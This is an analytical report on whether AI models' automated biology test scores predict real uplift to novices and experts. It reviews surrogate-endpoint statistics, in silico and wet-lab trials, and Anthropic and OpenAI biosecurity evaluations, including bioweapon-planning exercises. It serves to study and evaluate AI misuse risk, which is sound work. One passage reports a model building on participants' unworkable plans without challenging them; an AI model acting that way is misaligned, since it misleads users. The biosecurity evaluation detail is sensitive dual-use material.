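Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A trial that waits for strokes or deaths can take years, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. They call this substitute a *surrogate endpoint*.

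In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For this to be so, the surrogate S has to predict the outcome T. Once researchers know S, knowing the treatment Z must tell them nothing more about T:

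P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Prentice also required that any effect of the treatment on the surrogate change the average outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Applied loosely to AI, the equation would mean that two models with the same tier score help novices equally, even if their interfaces differ or one gives clearer answers.

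A well-known failure of a surrogate comes from heart medicine. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack have a higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. Doctors gave the drugs to more than 250,000 Americans a year (Fleming and Powers, 2012, *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*). The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then compared them with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

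Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Fleming and Powers attribute the paradox in this case to other effects of the drugs, which the heartbeat measurements did not capture. The standard checks on a surrogate can't fully rule out the paradox, according to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*.

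An AI with a high tier score and negative uplift would be a version of the same paradox. In safety testing, that error does limited harm, because the model would be less dangerous than it looked. The opposite error, where a tier score misses the way an AI helps novices, is more worrying. Researchers could have made a similar mistake in a trial of interferon for chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder. The drug reduced serious recurrent infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well patients' cells killed bacteria. The researchers had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main measure, and would have missed a large benefit if they had.

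Some surrogates do work. Fleming and Powers describe how researchers validated blood pressure as one by comparing drugs' effects on it with their effects on heart attacks, strokes and deaths across many randomised trials. The trials had about 500,000 patients in total, partly because the researchers checked each class of drug separately. Even then, changes in blood pressure predicted strokes very well and heart failure poorly.

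A measure validated in one setting may not be valid in another. Statins reduce heart disease by lowering cholesterol, but torcetrapib, from a newer class of drugs, improved cholesterol levels and increased deaths. Similarly, if researchers found a reliable relation between tier scores and uplift for people using chatbots, they would still have to check whether it held for AI agents.

Negative results can also be generalized too far. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the CAST result to heart conditions that the trial had not studied. Similarly, a single trial in which novices gained nothing from an AI is weak evidence about other tasks and later models.

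### Checking a score that belongs to no participant

Researchers can measure a medical surrogate, such as blood pressure, in a patient and later record whether the same patient has a stroke. A tier score describes the model, so participants in an uplift trial don't have scores of their own. Prentice's condition concerns individual patients, so there is no natural way to test it for tier scores.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, analyses the same difficulty for companies that change an AI product and want to skip the usual experiment on live users. The automated test scores the model's output, while the experiment measures what users do. Companies can still compare effects across many past changes to see whether those that most improved the test score also most improved users' results. Schultzberg proves that neither this relation nor Prentice's condition implies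 the other.

For uplift, each data point would pair one model's tier score on a set of tasks with the result of a human trial. Researchers would need many such pairs, and they would have to assume that the next model comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his analysis, and it is hard to defend when models, tools and users' habits change within months.

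Measurement error makes a test look less predictive than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example, the true effects on the test explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users (an R² of 0.6). Random error in both measurements reduces the observed figure to 24%. Companies could therefore dismiss a useful test because their experiments were imprecise.

Even a fairly strong relation may allow few decisions to be made without an experiment. Under Schultzberg's rule, a company releases a change, drops it, or runs the experiment. With the numbers in his example and a 5% risk of error allowed for each decision made without an experiment, the company would still have to run the experiment for about nine changes in ten. When he applied his method to 183 experiments from the archive of the media site Upworthy, the relation was so weak that all of them needed the live experiment.

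### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Schultzberg's rule treats two risks of error separately, and safety testers need to do the same. Using a low tier score to rule danger out depends on different assumptions from using a high one to rule it in.

Ruling out a large uplift requires fewer assumptions than predicting its size. If e and x can't exceed 1, then h can't exceed s, so uplift can't exceed the tier score. Testers don't need to know how well novices elicit or execute, because doing either poorly only lowers h. A model that completes 2% of the relevant tasks could provide at most 2 percentage points of uplift.

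This ceiling fails if users can get more from the model than the testers did, or if partial help is enough. The size of the testing effort matters, and AISI's warning about token limits applies here because a ceiling based on a small token limit could be several times too low. The tasks must also include the steps that stop novices.

The score also has to be very low. Suppose 1% of novices succeed without AI and the tier score is 10%. Then at most about 11% could succeed with the AI (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), which would still be an elevenfold increase. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people might try and how much harm one success could do.

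To conclude from a tier score that a model is dangerous, testers need all five assumptions to hold at least roughly. A tier score of 80% could correspond to an uplift of 76 points, 19 points or less than zero, depending on the values of e, x, p0 and d. Weir and Taylor describe the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can conclude that the true outcome also improves. The AI equivalent would be the lowest tier score at which uplift is reliably positive. Estimating it would require the same large collection of paired scores and trials.

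However, a developer doesn't have to prove uplift before it acts. It can treat a high score as a failure to rule out danger and add safeguards. If the score is misleading, legitimate users will face unnecessary restrictions. Adding safeguards is a reasonable precaution after a high score, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's in virology, but the score doesn't justify claiming that the model gives novices the abilities of an expert.

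Schultzberg points out that when a company stops running experiments on the changes its test has approved or rejected, it no longer collects the data that would show the test going wrong. OpenAI's procedure has this weakness, because a model that stays below the automated cutoffs may get no further testing. If new interfaces or more skilled users made low-scoring models more helpful, trials run only on high-scoring models might never reveal it. Schultzberg proposes running the experiment anyway on a random sample of the decided cases. For AI developers, that would mean occasionally running an uplift trial on a model that the automated tests had cleared.

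## Trials on written and computer-based biology tasks

In many biology trials, participants answer questions, write code or plan an experiment without entering a laboratory, and graders score what they submit. A model can attempt the same tasks alone, so researchers can directly compare its score with the scores of people who use it.

### Fifty-seven novices, eight sets of tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues published one such trial in February 2026 as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and recruited 57 of them in two groups.

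Ten participants, mostly from outside the sciences, had degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they worked through six sets of written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. They did the two sets of coding and design tasks, usually one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

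Most written questions had a 90-minute limit, while the longest task, a virology design project, allowed 13 hours. Control participants could use ordinary websites but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. Participants with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers.

After statistical adjustment, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The abstract incorrectly describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate". That figure is the odds ratio, and the ratio of success rates is about 3.4. This is still a large effect, and even the low end of the interval would be substantial.

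The scores are low partly because of the marking. In three of the question sets, participants had to select every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and one mistake meant no credit. A random guess would succeed once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. The researchers also counted how many statements each person needed to add or remove to reach the right answer. By this measure, participants with AI were closer to the right answer at every checkpoint.

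The table gives average scores. A dash means that the paper doesn't state the figure as a number.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
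| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, one of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with AI outscored the control arm on seven of the eight sets. They also outscored the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline, with molecular biology the exception. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison doesn't show how the experts would have scored with the same time or the same AI.

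### Solo scores and assisted scores

In this trial, the ratio of novices' assisted scores to the model's solo scores varied from test to test, so a developer who had only the solo scores could not have predicted the assisted ones. Novices reached about half of the model's score in molecular biology, 70% of it on LAB-Bench and all of it on the human pathogen questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored about 1.3 times as high as the best model.

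The 41.1% in the human pathogen result is an average over several models. The best model must have scored at least that much, so novices did not necessarily beat it.

People with AI most clearly outperformed the models on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions, but chance or access to the questions online could also explain the result. Some participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The set also had only 18 questions, with one participant listed for each. The 27.8% score matches five right answers out of 18, and with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 51%, a range that includes the best model's 21.1%.

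AI made no clear difference on the long virology task. The researchers had given every participant the published paper describing the underlying method, and they suspect this turned a search problem into a reading exercise. One control participant wrote that an AI seemed less necessary here than on tasks that required more searching.

The task's instructions for human participants also left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria for the last part, so the researchers marked people on the other seven. Two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero, so the models' average on this task reflects their safeguards as well as their ability. These problems make the result weak evidence that AI fails to help novices with long projects.

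On one of the three coding tasks, nobody in either group scored any points, so the trial provides little evidence about uplift on that task. Testing the model alone could show whether it was unable to do the task or the participants failed to get the answer out of it.

### Why the novices did not simply copy the model

On most of the sets, a participant could have scored higher by submitting the best model's answer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to under-reliance, meaning that people doubted or changed answers they should have accepted. Of the participants with AI, 80.5% asked a model directly for an answer at least once, but 83.1% checked a model's output, and 51.9% were unsure which model to believe. When Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about whether water could be used in a procedure, one participant researched the question separately.

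Although checking is usually good practice, a novice who can't judge the evidence may check a correct answer and talk themselves out of it. The researchers found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. They did not assign people to defer, though, so those participants may have differed in other ways. Deference helps only where the model is right more often than the person. In a real project, someone who accepts every answer could accept a single mistake that ruins the work.

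The novices were overconfident in their answers, though less so with AI. Those who said they were 100% confident averaged about 45% accuracy with AI and 35% without it.

Much of the evidence on behaviour comes from software that labelled participants' notes, and some of the labels look unreliable. The software recorded at least one AI refusal for 22% of participants in the control condition, who were not supposed to use AI. The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, but this does not show that they found it easy. Some may never have asked anything that a safeguard would block, and others may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

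### How far the result can be trusted

The hundreds of answers to the written questions came from only ten people. Alternating between working with and without an AI compares each person with themselves, so a naturally strong participant can't skew the result. But what people learned from the AI could help them later when they worked without it, which would make uplift look smaller than it was.

Other features could have made AI's benefit look larger. Participants knew whether they had AI, since there is no placebo for a chatbot. They could also stop once they felt they had made no progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint, and those without AI might have given up sooner. Participants on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to persist, though the researchers point out that this also gave them little reason to cheat.

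These novices may also not have been typical. Some had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the AI than most people would. One participant in the control condition mentioned drawing on "past wet lab work". But the thresholds set by OpenAI and Anthropic refer to people with a basic technical background, and most of the ten had less scientific training than that. The 47 programmers fit the description better, but each coding task had only about 15 participants.

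The models in this trial date from mid-2025. GPT-6.2 Astra alone scored about 61% on the virology test, more than twice what novices with AI scored in the trial.

### Writing a protocol

AISI tested a longer task, in which non-experts wrote a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

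The odds ratio is close to the one Zhang and colleagues found, but it is reported without the success rates of the two arms. An odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 20% of the AI arm wrote a feasible protocol if 5% of the control arm did, and about 67% if 30% of the control arm did.

Models can also write feasible protocols by themselves, so a non-expert mainly has to ask for the right protocol and avoid making it worse. Pencharz and colleagues thought their long-form test could be a helpful proxy for this kind of trial, and the direction of AISI's result supports them. A protocol still has to be carried out, and AISI observes that non-experts generally find protocols hard to follow as well as to write.

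### Developers' trials in 2024 and 2025

Early trials found little uplift. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some of whom used GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

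RAND published a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest the same month. Small teams planned a hypothetical biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Experts graded how workable the plans were, and the scores did not differ significantly. Average scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other than with the internet alone. The models refused some requests, so the study tested their safeguards along with their knowledge.

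Anthropic ran its own novice trials in 2025. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants wrote somewhat better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A few months later, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on a similar exercise, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. According to Zhang and colleagues, this uplift was part of the reason Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The trial was very small, and Zhang and colleagues also note that some earlier trials had only eight to ten participants.

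### Specialists with Claude in 2026

Anthropic has since turned to more highly trained people, because it already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's assessments now focus on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers.

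Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes how the model was tested. In one trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a known virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical items, and an error on any critical item would make the whole procedure fail.

| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
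|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. The best protocol still had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be a notable result, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above that.

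People using Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than people using its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance, so trials this small are a poor way to rank successive models.

The last two rows are more relevant to whether a proxy can work. Working alone as an agent, Mythos Preview did about as well as biologists who used it, and its five protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the protocols those biologists wrote. On this task, a model-only test would have come very close to the assisted result.

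Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's bar on the standard automated tests but missed it in the trial. On two long virology tasks, it scored 0.81 and 0.94, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 57.4%, compared with 22.1% for experts. The model also missed the bar when it did the trial's task alone, so poor use by the participants can't explain the difference. The more likely reason is that the trial used a different task and stricter marking.

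This suggests an inexpensive way to improve model-only testing. When trial participants produce a document, developers can give the model the same task and have the same graders mark its output under the same rubric. They would still need a control arm to measure uplift.

A second exercise had no control arm. Ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and outside experts judged how workable each plan was and how much the model had contributed. They found no plan that both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed. In several cases the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it.

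### What the newest safety judgements rest on

Anthropic now bases its judgements on both model-only tests and exercises that involve people, but most of the newest publicly described exercises are not controlled trials. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

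The card reports three automated tests for the threshold about people with basic technical training. Mythos 5.1 passed the two long virology tasks and the Virology Capabilities Test, but not a test of designing DNA fragments. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that the scores meaningfully indicate whether a design would work biologically. It concludes that the model "may" cross the threshold and applies the matching safeguards as a precaution.

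For the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic relied more on people. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 on biological scenarios gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a language model expert for 16 hours on a defensive problem, protecting a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and one team with a general microbiologist outscored a team with a specialist on every measure.

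Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. They may be right, but no team attempted the task without it. A team with only internet access would have shown whether the generalists caught up because of the AI or because the task required little specialist knowledge.

The same issue comes up with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card on two research exercises with 16 participants each, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Thirteen participants in the virus exercise and 14 in the metals exercise said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without it, up from 8.4 days for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. No report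 scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the novel-weapons threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have changed its decision. He also doubts that this method will catch a dangerous model in advance. Anthropic had set a numerical bar for the virus protocol trial in April, which made that result easier to interpret.

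Anthropic sometimes uses the word "uplift" more loosely in public. For example, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that "capability assessments" show the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. "Capability assessments" could cover trials, expert ratings and model-only tests, which are very different kinds of evidence.

OpenAI's published evidence relies more on model-only tests, such as those described earlier for GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In its 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google likewise compared the model's own answers to virology questions with experts' answers.

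### Are novices the wrong people to study?

Some biosecurity researchers think that trials should focus on trained people. They know what to ask, notice bad advice and can carry out good advice, so they should be able to use a new capability before novices can. On this view, by the time a trial shows that novices can do something dangerous, better-trained people may have been able to do it for years. Past attackers also had expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

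The main reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. If the biologists would succeed half the time, novices would carry out more successful attacks than biologists once they succeeded more than once in 3,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that willingness is equally common in both groups and that every successful attack does the same harm. Neither assumption is well supported, and a specialist might well cause far more damage.

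Those who favour studying specialists care mostly about how far a person can get with AI, while those who favour studying novices care about how many more people can reach a dangerous level. In the previous section's example, a model with a tier score of 80% raised a novice's chance of success from 5% to 24%, a gain of 19 points. By the same formula, a specialist whose elicitation and execution rates are both 90%, and who would succeed half the time alone, reaches 82%, a gain of 32 points. If the specialist would succeed 90% of the time alone, the gain is only 6 points. Either group can therefore gain more from a model with the same tier score, depending on how often the specialist would succeed without it.

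There is little evidence on whether experts or novices gain more. In OpenAI's 2024 study the biologists gained more than the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this could be an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 support that warning. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Anthropic's in-house science fellows also needed their own expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers.

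The trial by Zhang and colleagues can't settle this question because its experts had no AI. A better design would give novices and experts the same tasks, with and without AI, and measure both their improvement with AI and their final performance. Experts differ so much in experience that small groups of them are hard to compare, so each could complete two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, with half starting with AI.

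The safety frameworks describe people who fall between these two groups, such as a science graduate with some laboratory skills and one or two gaps in knowledge. Someone like this might gain more from AI than either a film student or a virologist, but the trials described here include few such people working on the written questions.

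## Trials in a physical biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran a trial in which novices had to do laboratory work themselves. Such work requires skills that a written plan doesn't test, such as keeping cells alive and noticing when a sample has gone bad. Most of the participants were science undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, so they were closer to the people described in the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds than were the film and English graduates who had answered written questions.

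### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a trial of 153 novices recruited around Boston. Novices were defined as adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

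There were five tasks. Participants warmed up with micropipetting, which means measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately. Three core tasks followed:

- cell culture, keeping human cells alive through several generations
- molecular cloning, joining DNA fragments into two plasmids
- virus production, making a harmless virus that cannot copy itself

The fifth task was to measure the amount of a particular RNA molecule in a sample. Together the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but for safety the researchers kept them separate and used low-risk materials.

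Participants received a goal for each task but no method. They had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as many times as they liked. Staff did not teach them, and they could not message anyone for help or study the tasks at home.

People in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They also got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so safeguards probably explain little of the result. All participants had a four-hour lesson on using AI before being randomly assigned to an arm. The researchers then blocked AI tools for the control arm, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four control participants later reported using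 AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Participants knew which arm they were in, but the staff who measured their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled those from different arms together before measurement. The outcomes were physical quantities, such as the share of cells still alive, so nobody had to judge whether a plan would work.

### Nine people finished

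Only nine participants completed all three core tasks, four in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the arm without AI (6.6%). The table gives Active Site's summary of the rates for each task and the risk ratios from the paper.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
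| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear result, at 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time (P = 0.059). That figure comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, and a two-sided test would give a weaker result.

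Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI arm's lead in cell culture success was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. This analysis removes people after random assignment, so the two groups may no longer be comparable, though nearly equal numbers dropped out of each. Among all participants, the AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Cell culture was the only one of the three core tasks with fairly convincing evidence that AI helped.

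The overall result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the control arm to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had also expected more people to finish than did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

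This analysis was chosen after the results were known, and it generalizes to all similar tasks from a sample of only five. It is still the best single summary of the trial. It suggests that these models gave these users a modest benefit, and that a very large one is unlikely.

### Why the steps and the endpoint disagree

The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting the right materials and producing a first correct plasmid. A larger share of the AI arm completed 21 of the 22. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.)

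This is weaker evidence against the null result than it looks, because the 22 steps are not independent. Someone who gets far into a task also counts at every earlier step, so a lead at the start tends to carry through to later steps. Some steps were also easy to pass. One required only that participants report having started, and another required only that they request some materials, even the wrong ones. A fairer analysis counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached. It gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further, depending on the task.

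The endpoint result has the opposite weakness, because it depends on so few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the 9 who finished were those who passed both virus production and cloning. In the AI arm, 14 people passed virus production, 12 passed cloning, and 4 passed both. In the control arm, 9 passed virus production, 14 passed cloning, and 5 passed both. Two more finishers with AI would have put the AI arm ahead.

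When people reason from tier scores to a whole job, they multiply the success rates for the separate tasks, which assumes that passing one task has no bearing on passing another. In this trial, that method would have predicted that 2.8% of the AI arm and 2.2% of the control arm would pass both tasks. The actual completion rate was nearly twice the predicted rate in the AI arm and about three times the predicted rate in the control arm, probably because capable or persistent people tended to pass both. The method would also have put the AI arm slightly ahead, whereas the trial put it slightly behind, though this difference in direction means little with numbers this small.

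At the end of the cloning task, 22 people in the AI arm produced at least one plasmid with few or no errors, compared with 18 in the control arm. Of these, 12 in the AI arm and 14 in the control arm went on to make both plasmids perfectly. AI may have helped more people get a nearly correct result without helping them finish, but this pattern could also be due to chance.

The result also depended on which step the researchers measured. Before the trial, they had chosen one milestone for each task. In virus production, ten people in each arm reached it, so the milestone alone showed no benefit from AI. The milestone was supposed to be easier than the final test, yet 14 people in the AI arm passed the final test. The researchers had lowered the threshold for that test after the study, before they knew which results belonged to which arm, because they had given participants too little DNA to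 expect the original yield.

### What solo scores would have predicted

The researchers picked these models because they did well on biology tests. One of the trial's authors notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialities (METR, 2026). AISI found that the best models of 2025 were up to 90% better than human experts at giving troubleshooting advice for laboratory experiments. Anyone who took such scores as a measure of what novices could now do would have expected far more than four people in 77 to finish.

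Written trials would also have been a poor guide to the laboratory result. On Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks, novices with models of about the same generation were roughly 3.4 times as accurate as novices without them, which is above the upper end of the credible interval for the laboratory.

Part of the difference arises because a success rate can't exceed 100%. In cell culture, 55% of the control arm succeeded, so AI could have raised the rate by a factor of at most about 1.8. But the control arm's success rates in cloning, virus production and RNA measurement were between 7% and 18%, low enough for AI to triple them, and it didn't triple any.

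A breakdown by task might seem more promising than one overall score. Cloning involves a lot of reading and working with DNA sequences on a computer, which suits a language model. Cell culture depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so a text-based assistant should help less. The figures from pilot simulations that the researchers used to plan the trial's size follow this pattern.

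| Core task | Expected change with AI | Observed change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | +5 points | +13.6 points |
| Molecular cloning | +27 points | −2.8 points |
| Virus production | +21 points | +6.3 points |
| All three | +21.6 points | −1.4 points |

AI helped most with cell culture and least with cloning, the opposite of what was expected. The intervals are wide, so the true order is uncertain, but a 27-point gain in cloning is well outside the range consistent with the data.

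No single discount on a tier score would have predicted the results for cell culture, virus production and cloning. In the formula from earlier in the report, h is the chance that AI gets a novice through a task they would otherwise have failed. In cell culture, h was about 0.30. In virus production it was about 0.07, partly because many people never qualified to attempt the task. In cloning, AI produced no measurable benefit.

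The control arm also provides evidence about the tier labels. METR's author considers this one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed about what novices could do unaided. More than half of the control arm learned cell culture from websites and videos within eight weeks. If testers had labelled that task "specialist" and assumed that novices would fail it, they would have credited AI with successes that novices could have achieved using only the internet.

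### How the novices used the models

People in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, and 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. METR's author suggests that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, in which case the trial would understate how much the models could help a more skilled user.

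The evidence for this is mixed. Within the AI arm, neither heavier use nor more uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. This doesn't rule out a benefit from better use, because people who are stuck may ask more questions. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning were a better predictor. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success, compared with about 1.8 times for being in the AI arm.

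Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard tasks.

Conversation logs show that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the models often recommended the wrong fragments and materials for cloning, which required analysing DNA sequences. The AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control arm, but was no quicker to request the right ones.

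### Twenty-nine workable plans

Many readers took the null result as evidence that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as how to handle cells without contaminating them. If novices fail because they lack it, they will still fail with a chatbot that answers every question correctly.

The original data on cloning seemed to support this. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to make both plasmids, so it looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the physical lab work.

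Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the laboratory notebooks and the conversations with the models. As Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, explain, many participants had requested several DNA fragments, with the correct ones somewhere among them. Requesting the right fragments didn't mean using them. The reanalysis therefore counted what each person actually used in their last attempt:

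| Stage of the cloning task (AI arm) | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Made both plasmids | 12 |

So 29 people, rather than the 56 originally counted, went into the hands-on step with a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded. Out of 56, the rate would have been 21%.

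Choosing the fragments is a computer task that takes no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues had picked it because they expected a model with enough context to get it right, but the mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice. Some of what looked like poor execution was actually poor elicitation or a lack of ability in the model.

As a rough calculation, suppose a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench. About 25 people would have finished the cloning task, or 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. Instead of a null result on this task, the AI arm would have had a lead of 14 percentage points without any improvement in manual skill.

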